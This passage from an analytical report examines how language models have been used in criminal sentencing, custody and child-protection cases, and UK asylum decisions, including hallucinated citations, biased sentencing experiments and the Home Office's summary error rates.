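The law wouldn't have helped in Chicago even if Illinois had passed it. Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524* explains that the law covers state and local agencies and applies when AI drafts a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report. A federal agent who gives ChatGPT a sentence and some photographs appears to meet neither condition. Calder and colleagues cite Utah's SB 180, also from 2025, as another sign of interest in regulating police use of AI.

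### A chatbot's phrase in a judgment

A judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, left text written by a chatbot in a criminal judgment. In June 2025 the judge, sitting alone, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. The prosecution relied heavily on footage from neighbours' security cameras. A police officer who watched the footage said he recognised the man. A forensic expert could not make a full technical comparison, but found that the person in the images closely resembled him. The prosecutors never played the video at the trial.

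The defence called witnesses who said the man had been working elsewhere, and it asked the judge to exclude the footage and the expert's report. It said it had never been able to check the records of how police copied the video. It also said the expert's report was dated later than the day announced for the examination, and that the change had kept it from taking part. The judge rejected both objections in part IV of the judgment. Just above part IV was a line in Spanish that means "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

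The appeal judges noticed the line when they examined the trial judge's answer to these objections. In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), all three voted to annul the conviction and order a new trial before a different judge. At the new trial, the prosecutors would not be allowed to show the video they had left out of the first.

The appeal judges accepted that a judge may use AI. Chubut's rules allow it as an aid, but require a person to check the output and forbid judges to delegate decisions to it. The appeal judges were troubled because they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had tidied up the judge's own paragraphs or worked out the answer to the defence's objections. The judge had not named the tool or recorded the prompt, and because the citations had been removed, nobody could check the sources behind the reasoning.

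The appeal judges raised further points. Carina Estefanía took the leftover line as proof that the trial judge had not properly reviewed the text, and said that without it the court would never have known about the chatbot. Martín Zacchino noted that part IV described the video as "presented and reproduced", although nobody had played it at the trial. Hernán Dal Verme asked whether the chatbot had information about the defendant's earlier conviction for property offences, and whether this could have biased its answer. He also checked the record of the spoken verdict for reasons that might make up for the flaws in the written ones, and found none.

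The prosecutors challenged the annulment, and on 13 March 2026 the provincial high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The ruling relied on the principle that a court may annul a judgment only if an irregularity has substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. Uncertainty about how a judge had prepared the text did not meet that standard. The high court held that because judges deliberate in secret, an appeal court must assess the reasons they publish, not the materials they used to reach them. Judges have a duty to follow the AI rules, but a breach does not by itself invalidate a judgment.

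The high court sent the defence's appeal back to Esquel for a new panel to decide. Nine months after the conviction, no appeal court had yet ruled on whether the camera evidence was valid.

The high court has a point. Judges have always drawn on textbooks and earlier judgments without listing everything they read, and a new trial is a drastic remedy for uncertainty about who drafted a few paragraphs. But its approach assumes that written reasons are good evidence that somebody thought about the question, and a model can write respectable reasons for either admitting or excluding the video. An appeal judge can spot a factual error, such as the claim about playing the video, but can't tell from polished reasons whether anyone weighed the objection. Since the high court does not require judges to record which tools they used, a defendant may learn about a chatbot only if another judge accidentally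 leaves its opening line in the text.

### Models as sentencing judges

In *State v. Loomis*, the COMPAS case mentioned earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a judge could consider the risk score at sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence and judges received written warnings about its limits. Loomis lost because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. A court could apply the same rule to a language model's recommendation, but the rule would be harder to enforce, because a judge who simply followed the recommendation could have the model write the other grounds too.

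Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested how models would sentence defendants. They took 1,100 real Chinese criminal judgments and varied 65 characteristics that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. They excluded crimes for which a characteristic could be legally relevant, such as bribery when the characteristic was the defendant's occupation. The characteristics had 161 possible values in all, which gave 177,100 versions of the cases. They ran these through 16 models.

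Because the versions of a case differ in only one detail, the researchers could estimate how much that detail changed the sentence. In simplified form, they fitted

ln(*S* + 1) = *case* + *detail* + *ε*,

where *S* is the sentence in months, *case* covers everything that the versions of one case share, *detail* is the effect of the changed characteristic and *ε* is random variation. They made 96 such comparisons for each model. At a 10% significance level, chance alone would produce about ten apparent effects, so they tested whether each model had more than chance could explain. At the least random setting, 14 of 15 models did.

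These biases often matched those earlier research had found in human courts. Where the defendant's sex made a difference, the models generally gave women lighter sentences. Where household registration made a difference, they tended to punish people registered in rural areas more severely. Changing one irrelevant detail altered the result in more than 15% of cases on average, although some of these changes may be random.

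The models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence can be at most 100% too short, so some of the models' sentences must have been far longer than the real ones.

Models that came closer to the real sentences also showed more bias, which supports the earlier warning about scoring a model by its agreement with judges. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step, so current ones may predict sentences much better. But among the models tested, newer and larger ones were no less biased.

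Hu and colleagues did not ask human judges to sentence the altered cases, so they can't say whether judges would have been more consistent. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* compares models with people, but on a much smaller scale. It tested five models on short invented cases that differed in one detail, with a target of ten valid answers per case, and compared the average differences with results from earlier human studies.

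| What changed | Difference among people | Difference among models |
|---|---|---|
| A student became a victim because someone broke her iPad | Rated 0.5 points more moral out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points more moral |
| A prestigious company, not an ordinary one, discriminated against staff | Damages 3 times as high | Damages 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| A doctor, not a receptionist, stole from patients | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
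| An expert witness came from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points more likely out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely |

These figures show the weaker halo effect and stronger favouring of victims mentioned earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no valid answers in the last two tests. The human figures come from different cases, and some concern jurors rather than judges, so small differences between people and models mean little.

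Individual answers also varied widely around the averages. Ratings of how likely a death sentence was ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10 within models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash set damages from $20 million to $325 million. A model with a small average bias could therefore still be dangerous for a defendant whose sentence depended on a single answer. When answers vary this much, it makes more sense for the model to abstain than for a court to run it many times and average the results.

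Human judges are inconsistent too. The study cites an experiment in which rolls of rigged dice influenced sentencing decisions on identical facts. Comparing the consistency of models and judges would require giving both the same files several times, which neither study did. The smaller one suggests that AI could flag sentences that depart from the usual pattern, so that the judge reconsiders them before finalising them. The judge would still make the decision, but if the usual pattern is biased, the warnings could discourage a judge from departing from it.

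### Appeals and evidence for the defence

A language model can add new mistakes to an appeal, which is a chance to correct earlier ones. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* describes a brief that Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico lawyer, filed for a man serving life for murder. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief contained witnesses and police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, apparently including a description of the shooter's clothes.

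In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. Aarons called it an honest mistake and said he had not understood how much AI could "hallucinate" facts.

Lawyers more often file invented precedents, as in the family cases described in the next section. Invented testimony is harder to catch because someone has to check the trial record, which is the work Aarons had hoped to avoid. The court caught the error and imposed the fine while the appeal was still pending. But by then the client's lawyer was a public defender who had taken over the case only a week earlier.

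LLMs can also help people bring claims they otherwise couldn't. California's Racial Justice Act lets people challenge a conviction or sentence by showing racial disparities in how the state charged or sentenced similar cases. The first step requires statistics, and public defenders rarely have statisticians. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) describes a system from the nonprofit Redo.io that produces statistical reports for these claims.

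The system uses ordinary software, not the model, to compare outcomes for people in one county with similar prior records and to calculate the size and uncertainty of any disparity. The model then receives the figures and explains what they show, where they conflict and what can't be concluded from the data. A lawyer must review every report before filing it.

Explaining the figures correctly still takes care. Suppose that 30 of 100 Black defendants and 15 of 100 white defendants with similar records received a certain sentence. The relative risk is 30% divided by 15%, or 2. The odds ratio is 30/70 divided by 15/85, or about 2.4. Both figures are correct, but it would be wrong to say that Black defendants were "2.4 times as likely" to receive the sentence, and a prosecutor could use the mistake to attack a sound claim. Checking that statement against the calculated figures is much easier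 for the lawyer than checking a summary of a 240-page file.

Komarla and Szymanski tested 11 model configurations on 18 reports and chose a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which took 55 seconds and cost about eight cents per report. They then assessed 30 reports on nine criteria. A GPT model acting as judge gave an average score of 0.92 out of 1, up 0.21 from the previous version, and three human experts gave 0.88, up 0.10. Comparing the different statistical methods remained a weak point, scoring 0.74 from the GPT judge and 0.76 from the experts.

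The experts hardly agreed with one another, although their average score looks reassuring. Their agreement was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Komarla and Szymanski took this as a sign that the scoring criteria were unclear and decided to revise the system instead of releasing that version. A lawyer reviewing one of these reports would therefore do better to check each claim against the calculated figures than to rely on a general impression of the report's quality.

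## Child custody and child protection

A family court has to decide how a child should live for years to come, whereas a criminal trial is mostly about what a defendant did. The family court usually asks what is in the *best interests of the child*. Courts also apply that standard in child protection, where the state may remove a child from both parents.

### Why "best interests" is hard for a model

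Deciding what is best for a child takes a forecast and a value judgement. Suppose the judge in Leo's case expects weekends with Tomas to improve Leo's relationship with his father by 10 points and to make his life less stable by 6. If the two count equally, the weekends are good for Leo. If stability counts twice as much, they are bad for him, because 12 is more than 10. More generally, a judge compares each possible arrangement *a* by something like

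*V*(*a*) = *w*₁*x*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*x*₂(*a*) + …,

where each *x* is a forecast effect on the child and each *w* is how much that effect matters. No judge writes this down, but two judges who agree on every forecast can still disagree about the weights.

The law gives little guidance on how to weigh the factors in a custody decision. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions under which the Czech Constitutional Court treats shared care as the default. The parent must have a biological tie to the child and be able to meet the child's needs, and the arrangement must preserve the child's identity and family bonds. The court must also consider the child's wishes, but the conditions don't specify how much weight to give those of a six-year-old.

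The forecasts are hard to correct because nobody sees how Leo would have fared under the other order. If he has supervised visits, comparing him with children who had unsupervised weekends doesn't show this, since judges order supervision for families that already look more dangerous.

A developer can therefore train or test a model only on what judges decided, and judges' decisions change over time. Harašta and colleagues report that Czech mothers received sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, while the share going to both parents rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. A model that matched the 2012 rulings perfectly would now be out of date. Rulings may also depend on the judge. *The Judge Variable* (2025) predicts custody decisions from features such as each parent's requests and the child's conflicts with either parent, and it challenges prediction methods that ignore which judge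 is deciding.

That is also an argument for using a model, which could give each factor the same weight for every family. But somebody would have to choose those weights openly. Nobody has chosen the weights an LLM gives these factors, and they may shift with the wording of the request.

The facts in a custody dispute come mostly from two parents who each want the court to believe them. Harašta and colleagues cite research showing that LLMs make mistakes when evidence is contradictory, and that the amount and order of the evidence can bias them. If so, a parent could gain an advantage just by filing more pages. Judges have similar weaknesses, but they can question both parents and ask for evidence that neither has offered.

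### A copied passage in a child's case

Even expert evidence may fit both parents' accounts, as it did in the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026). H.C.'s separated parents shared custody of him. His mother asked a Fresno court for a restraining order to protect him from his father, alleging that the father had recently hit him four times. The father denied ever abusing his son. A doctor retained for the case thought an injury to the boy's neck was consistent with "partial ligature marks", but concluded that it fitted both abuse and the father's explanation.

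After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief with two serious errors. The brief cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005), which does not exist, to argue that the father's behaviour was not bad enough to count as disturbing the peace. A 2004 case has that name, but it concerned a father's request to change a custody order.

The brief also misstated the test for abuse. California law lists four kinds of abuse, any one of which is enough:

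- causing or trying to cause bodily injury, intentionally or recklessly
- sexual assault
- putting someone in reasonable fear of imminent serious injury
- other behaviour that a court may prohibit under a separate section of the Family Code, which covers harassment and disturbing the peace

The father's lawyer treated the third item as a requirement in every case. On that reading, a parent who hit a child could avoid an order if the child did not fear serious injury.

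The mother's lawyer told the judge about both errors. The judge then refused the order in a ruling that reproduced the passage almost word for word, including the nonexistent case and the wrong test. The ruling replaced the mother's name, "Bethany", with "Mother". Both the brief and the ruling had a space after one section symbol and none after the next, which the appeal court took as a sign that the judge may have copied and pasted the passage.

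The mother asked by the deadline for a statement of the factual and legal grounds for the decision, and the judge never replied. (The section on accountability also covers the duty to give reasons.) On 28 May 2026, more than 17 months after the ruling, the Court of Appeal reversed it and sent the case to a new judge. It did not decide whether the father had abused H.C. The opinion is unpublished, so California courts generally can't rely on it as precedent.

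The opinion does not identify the source of the fictitious case in the brief. An opposing lawyer checked the citation, found the problem and reported it to the judge, who had full authority to reject the passage but adopted it anyway. Human review could fail in the same way if a court relies on an opposing lawyer and a judge to catch a model's errors.

### From a Reddit article to a court order

The rule that decided H.C.'s appeal came from *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), known as *Campos and Munoz*, a California Court of Appeal case about custody of a dog. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of the dog, Kyra, who lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. A friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article about pet custody that described a "watershed" decision, *Marriage of Twigg*. The case was fictitious, but Munoz cited it in her declaration to the court. Her lawyer and cousin, Roxanne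 Bonar, had also cited it in a letter, along with a second nonexistent case.

Torres's lawyer did not notice that the two cases were fictitious. The court commissioner refused Torres's request and told the lawyer to write up the order, which cited both cases. The commissioner approved it, and Bonar then cited the cases on appeal. When Torres finally objected, Bonar insisted that *Twigg* was genuine and supplied a decision date and two more citations, all of which were also fictitious. She later said she had assumed somebody had already checked the citations because they were in the court's record. She also conceded that she might have got false information about the cases from AI tools.

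The *Twigg* case cited in the commissioner's order was as fictitious as the one on Reddit, but a lawyer could now point to a court that had relied on it.

The appeal court held that a judge who relies "in material part" on fictional authorities abuses their discretion, which is a ground for overturning decisions that the law leaves to the judge. It accepted that the commissioner might have reached the same result lawfully. But the fictitious cases emphasised the parties' well-being and stability, and so might have influenced how much weight those factors received. Custody decisions depend heavily on how the judge weighs such factors, so an invented precedent can do harm even if every fact in the order is true.

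The court nevertheless upheld the order. Torres had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not objected to the citations. The court fined Bonar $5,000 and, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases*, reported her to the state bar.

H.C.'s mother won her appeal partly because her lawyer had checked the father's citations at once. A parent without a lawyer probably wouldn't have checked them, and might then lose the right to object to them. But the court called the circumstances in *Campos and Munoz* highly unusual, so it might be more lenient with a parent who had not drafted the order.

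A Georgia court had made a similar mistake earlier, in a divorce. Its order refusing to reopen the case cited two nonexistent decisions, and the husband's lawyer had apparently prepared it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside and required a new hearing. Karabin (2025) reports in *Georgia judge issues order based on AI-hallucinated case law* that the appeal judges fined the lawyer $2,500 and saw signs of AI drafting, but could not be certain that AI had caused the false citations.

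### Does the parent's sex change the answer?

A model can also be unfair to a parent without inventing anything. Harašta and colleagues wrote a divorce scenario set in the Czech Republic and asked four small or older models what share of the children's time each parent should have. One version named the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. In each run, one parent had one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking or violence towards the children. The researchers ran each combination 20 times per model, and 2,494 of the 2,880 runs produced a usable answer.

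This table shows the average percentage of time that the models gave to the parent with the problem, across all nine problems.

| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 32.8 | 35.4 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 27.3 | 33.0 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 38.5 | 40.7 | 41.6 |

Every model gave Eve more time than Adam, but Eve also earned less and had taken parental leave, so the gap isn't due to sex alone. A fairer comparison is between Eve and Parent2, who has the same history. The name Eve raised the parent's time by 14.4 points with Claude Haiku, 3.6 with GPT-5 nano and 2.8 with Gemini, and lowered it by 0.8 with Llama. The name Adam lowered the parent's time by between 0.4 and 1.8 points compared with Parent1.

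The large effect for Claude Haiku looks suspicious. It apparently gave Eve 68% of the parenting time when she was violent towards Adam, but only 51% when she had depression. Parent2 received 30% for the same violence, which is close to the 32% left for Adam in Eve's case. Controlling behaviour shows the same pattern, with 60% for Eve and 38% for Parent2. Some of the recorded answers may have been the other parent's share, but this is hard to check because the researchers generally didn't keep the models' full replies.

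The smaller differences may be real, but Harašta and colleagues did not test whether they could be due to chance, and they call their results preliminary. They also did not give the scenario to Czech judges. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how biased current models are, but it is a good reason to test any model with the parents' names swapped before a court or a parent relies on it.

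The main concern in the research was parents who ask a chatbot what custody arrangement to expect. A father who is told he'll get a quarter of the parenting time may accept a bad settlement, and no judge will see the answer that persuaded him.

### Models in child-protection records

Social workers produce much of the evidence in child-protection cases, and some now use LLMs to write it. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, describes a report to a children's court about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences. The report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the doll among the parents' strengths because they had provided "age-appropriate toys".

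The worker had used ChatGPT to help draft the report, and a manager had approved it. A department lawyer noticed the report's strange language about a week after it went to the court, and the department replaced it. The error did not change the outcome, but it could have left a child in danger. The error in Leo's file would instead keep a child from a safe parent.

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. One document praised a mother's "genuine care and unwavering dedication". None of the other documents seemed to distort the risk assessment as badly as the report about the doll. The reviewers often couldn't tell whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from poor social work, because the unit had problems with both. The department also couldn't see what staff had typed into ChatGPT, so it had no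 reliable way to find out.

OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child-protection staff until 5 November 2026. The incident happened in 2023, and a current model would be less likely to miss the contradiction about the doll. But a worker could still give it incomplete notes, and a manager could sign a fluent report without reading it closely.

Social workers also use AI to transcribe and write up their conversations with families. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the British charity CARE, summarises research from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found such tools in 85 local authorities. Some had put false warnings of suicidal thoughts into people's official records. The institute's Imogen Parker still argues, in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026), that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, provided that somebody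 reviews the output properly. That extra time might prevent more mistakes than the tools introduce, but nobody can know without counting both the mistakes prevented and those introduced.

Using language models to read case records raises different problems from using them to write records. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with a Canadian child-welfare agency that wanted to know why it stayed involved with some families for so long. The agency's data covered 720 families and 52,748 case notes. For 100 of the families, the researchers used a small model, Llama 3.1, to label whether each note showed work on an agreed activity, such as a parent learning to control his anger. One researcher also labelled these 6,031 notes by hand, consulting colleagues at the agency about unclear ones.

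The model did best on short cases. Its labels matched the human labels on 80% of notes in cases that lasted up to 145 days and 73% in cases that lasted 233 to 387 days. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, fell from 0.60 to 0.40. It was 0.47 in the longest cases.

Most of the decline came from irrelevant notes that the model marked as relevant. It made this error on 27% of the irrelevant notes in short cases and 47% in the 233-to-387-day group. It missed 13% to 15% of the relevant notes in every group. An agency that relied on these labels could think that a family was working on its problems when the caseworker was dealing with a new crisis.

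A better model would avoid some of these errors. Llama didn't recognise local hospital acronyms, and because the researchers had removed names for privacy, it often couldn't tell which parent had done something. Other disagreements had no clear answer. Under one family's plan, the agency was supposed to find the parents a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating. Managers might not count that as progress on the plan, since mediation isn't a caseworker's job, while caseworkers might count it because it helped the family.

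The social workers on the research team still thought such a tool could be useful for finding themes in long records and identifying gaps in the help a family had received. They preferred it to software that gives each family a single risk score. Caseworkers sometimes override faulty scores, as in the study of child-abuse hotline workers in a later section.

### When a chatbot hears one parent

Parents often consult a chatbot long before a judge or social worker sees the case. Suppose Irena tells one that Tomas was drunk when he picked up their child, Leo, and asks whether she can have his visits supervised. She doesn't know that Tomas took a blood test, so the chatbot may well tell her that she has a strong case. Tomas tells his chatbot that the test was clean, and it tells him that he should get ordinary weekend visits. Although both parents were honest, each now has a reason to reject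 a compromise.

In a Wall Street Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times, Dalvin Brown describes a business owner who asked a chatbot whether a judge would reduce his spousal support because he was taking less money out of his company. The chatbot predicted an easy win without asking about his financial statements or spending. He persuaded a lawyer to follow its strategy, and about a year later a judge refused the reduction. His next law firm hired an accountant, who found that many of the company's products had spoiled. A judge has now tentatively put the payments on hold. The man apparently had a reasonable case, but the chatbot's confident prediction gave him no reason to look for evidence for it.

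The Hindustan Times story also cites Damien Charlotin, whose database of AI errors in court lists 148 family-law rulings in which judges pointed out invented citations or other likely AI mistakes. Over 100 of those rulings are from 2026. The database can't be used to measure how often AI misleads parents, because it includes only errors that a judge noticed and mentioned, and judges now look for them more carefully. In *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh told the Los Angeles Times that there may be thousands of unnoticed AI fabrications across all kinds of cases. Any count of court errors would also miss bad advice that leads a parent to refuse a settlement.

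A parent's use of a chatbot can also harm the other parent. In a Denver custody case, a father who mostly represented himself made nine filings that appeared to be AI-written, several of them accusing the mother of breaking court orders. Her lawyer said the filings frightened her and called this a possible form of "litigation abuse". Someone with a grudge could always file baseless motions, but a chatbot lets them write each one at almost no cost, while the other parent may have to pay a lawyer to answer it.

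But many parents can't afford a lawyer. Logan Burns, a father in Georgia, faced a $7,000 fee for a lawyer in Montana, where his wife had taken their children. He paid $19.99 a month for ChatGPT instead. He learned from it that a state can usually decide custody only after a child has lived there for six months, and he wrote to the judge that the court had no authority over the case. But the rule has an exception for emergencies, and Burns had filed an emergency request himself, so he had to apologise to the judge. He later got temporary custody, though the case continues, and he still credits the chatbot with helping him.

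In the English case *D (a child) (recusal)*, a mother without a lawyer used AI to help prepare a document that cited nonexistent cases. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* (2025), Lord Justice Baker found her use of AI "entirely understandable" and cleared her of any intention to mislead the court. He said that AI could help people prepare cases if they used it properly, but that everyone, with or without a lawyer, must make sure the cases they cite are genuine and support their argument.

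That duty is much harder for a parent than for a lawyer. Irena can easily check a chatbot's timeline of Leo's school absences, because she was there, and she can ask it to explain a court form or set out the best argument for Tomas. But if it cites a precedent to support her case, she has to find and understand the judgment herself, which is what she needed help with.

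## Immigration and asylum decisions

An asylum seeker often has even less evidence than a parent in a custody case. People who flee rarely bring police reports or hospital records, so a claim may rest mostly on the person's own account. An official has to decide whether that account is credible and whether the person would be in danger after returning home. A detail that appears late, or in only one version of the account, can count heavily against the claim.

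Solicitors Journal's *AM and another v Secretary of State for the Home Department* describes one such case. AM, an Iraqi Kurdish woman, said that a cousin she had once been due to marry had come to her home with armed men, and that someone had pointed a gun at her and her daughter. A tribunal dismissed her appeal in 2024. It thought her credibility was damaged, partly because she had given inconsistent information about identity documents and had mentioned threats to her mother only at a late stage. In 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed her challenge because the tribunal had never decided whether the main events had happened.

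An AI-written summary can easily create the same kind of problem, although that case did not involve AI. Suppose a woman says in her interview that armed men came to her house twice, the second time after her brother left prison. The summary records only that armed men came to her house. Months later, her lawyer mentions the second visit in a letter, and a caseworker who remembers the summary thinks this detail is new and suspiciously convenient. A summary that is too precise can do similar harm. If she said "towards the end of winter" and the summary gives February, a document dated March will seem to contradict her.

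In both examples the transcript shows that she was consistent, so a caseworker who goes back to it can put the mistake right.

### The Home Office's two tools

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, gives its caseworkers two tools that run on a language model. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Policy Search tool, which works like a chatbot, answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the relevant country policy information notes. Officials use these notes to assess whether someone can safely return. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers can't decide a claim using either tool alone, and those who use the search tool still need to open the full policy note.

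The British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group reported in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that the search tool and the interview summary tool both use OpenAI's GPT-4o. All asylum decision-makers got the search tool from July 2025, and the summaries followed in April 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that no published government document names the model.

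GPT-4o, the model that summarises asylum interviews, came out in May 2024, the month the Home Office began its pilot. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2, so results for the newest models are weak evidence of how well the summaries work. Part of the gap is due to caution, since an office that tests a model properly before using it will always be somewhat behind, but the Home Office could have tested a newer model during the 16 months between the end of its pilots and the full rollout of the summaries.

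Both tools write new text. Johari (2026) argues that this matters legally, because the summary reconstructs the applicant's account without showing where it departs from the original. The summaries in the pilot also did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the software simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. A page number would let a caseworker check in a few seconds how often the armed men came. Instead, the caseworker has to search 50 pages, and nothing in the summary suggests that this detail needs checking.

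### What the pilot tested

The Home Office tested the summaries in two eight-week phases in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used them and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 fewer minutes reviewing transcripts on average, a 32% saving. In a separate trial, the search tool saved 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. These savings are rough estimates because caseworkers recorded their own times and the Home Office chose offices based on availability, so they may not be typical.

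Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. Reviewers later checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without summaries. This comparison included only summaries that specialists had approved, so it doesn't show how inaccurate or incomplete ones would affect decisions.

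The comparison was also too small to rule out moderate harm. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without, and reviewers checked only some of the decisions. Even if they had checked them all, an increase in wrong outcomes from 6% to 10% could easily have been mistaken for chance.

Caseworkers had mixed opinions of the summaries. Only 26 answered a survey after the first phase. Of those, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in them. Of the 39 who answered a survey on the search tool, 79% were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately and 5% (two people) were not.

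None of the caseworkers interviewed about the summaries thought a summary had influenced a decision. That is weak evidence, since the people who read Amazon's product summaries in the experiment described earlier often underestimated the effect on their own opinions. It's also unclear how the summaries saved 23 minutes. A summary can speed up a careful rereading by reminding the caseworker what the claim is about, and some users did describe it as a refresher. But caseworkers may have saved some of the time by reading less of the transcript, and then they may miss a detail that the summary left out.

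### Checks after the rollout

The Home Office checked far fewer summaries once all caseworkers could use them. Open Rights Group found that specialists reviewed 0.3% of those generated between April and July 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* puts this at 203 summaries out of an estimated 70,000 cases. Of the 203, 22% failed a first assessment, or 45 summaries by Illingworth's count. At a second stage, specialists examined 56 summaries and failed 30.

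If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, 45 failures would put the true failure rate between about 17% and 28%, with 95% confidence. But Open Rights Group calls the exercise "dip sampling", which means checking a selection of cases that isn't necessarily random. If the specialists concentrated on summaries that caseworkers had complained about, the overall rate would be lower.

Open Rights Group also found it unclear what made a summary fail, so a wrong date and an invented arrest may count the same. It describes the failed summaries as "not fit for use" and counts the 30 second-stage failures against all 203 summaries, a rate of 15%. That rate is the better estimate if the second stage was a correction of the first. If the 30 were summaries that had passed the first stage, total failures could be as high as 75 of 203, or 37%.

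Even the 15% figure is worrying. If it holds for all 70,000 cases, caseworkers received about 10,000 summaries that a specialist would have rejected. In the pilot, they would have received none of these.

A random sample of 203 summaries, or 0.3% of the total, estimates the overall error rate almost as well for 70,000 summaries as it would for 7,000. But it is too small to find errors that affect one group. If 2% of applicants speak a particular dialect, only about four of them will be in the sample. The model could misread all four interviews, and those failures would hardly stand out among the other 41 failures. The sample also doesn't help the applicants whose summaries nobody checked.

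The search tool now gets even less scrutiny. In April, the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that experts kept testing a tool after its introduction, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August another minister had confirmed that testing of the search tool had stopped. Norris also said that the Home Office logs caseworkers' questions, so an auditor could still check the logs for errors.

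Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it has a reason to choose unflattering figures. But it took its evidence from ministers' answers and letters and from freedom of information responses. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the group commissioned, argues that the tools are probably unlawful, but it is not a court ruling.

The group also questions whether the tools have sped anything up. It calculates that the average number of initial decisions per month since April was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. The time saved in the pilot therefore hasn't yet produced faster decisions overall, though the tools didn't necessarily cause the slowdown, because staffing and priorities also affect both numbers.

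The Home Office has replied that people decide asylum claims. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information. The Home Office also said that it regularly checks the tools' performance and will publish new evaluations. The borders inspector, who monitors the Home Office's immigration work, has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing what to inspect next year.

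The reply answers the charge that a model is refusing people by itself, but not the case where a trained caseworker relies on a faulty summary without rereading the transcript. That amounts to using the model alone. Applicants can't correct the error because they can't see the summary. The section on accountability covers this problem.

### How good are the decisions people make?

Faulty summaries might be tolerable if caseworkers made just as many mistakes without them. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the borders inspector, gives some idea of how often caseworkers made mistakes before the full rollout of the summaries. It covers the quality of decisions up to late 2025. The Home Office reviews a sample of its own decisions, with these results.

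| Period | Decisions reviewed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory, right outcome | Unsatisfactory, wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 998 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 3,069 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 3,040 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

None of the Home Office's main decision-making units was meeting the department's target of 75% satisfactory. The Home Office reported 62% for the latest period, which the inspectors couldn't reconcile with their own figure of 54%.

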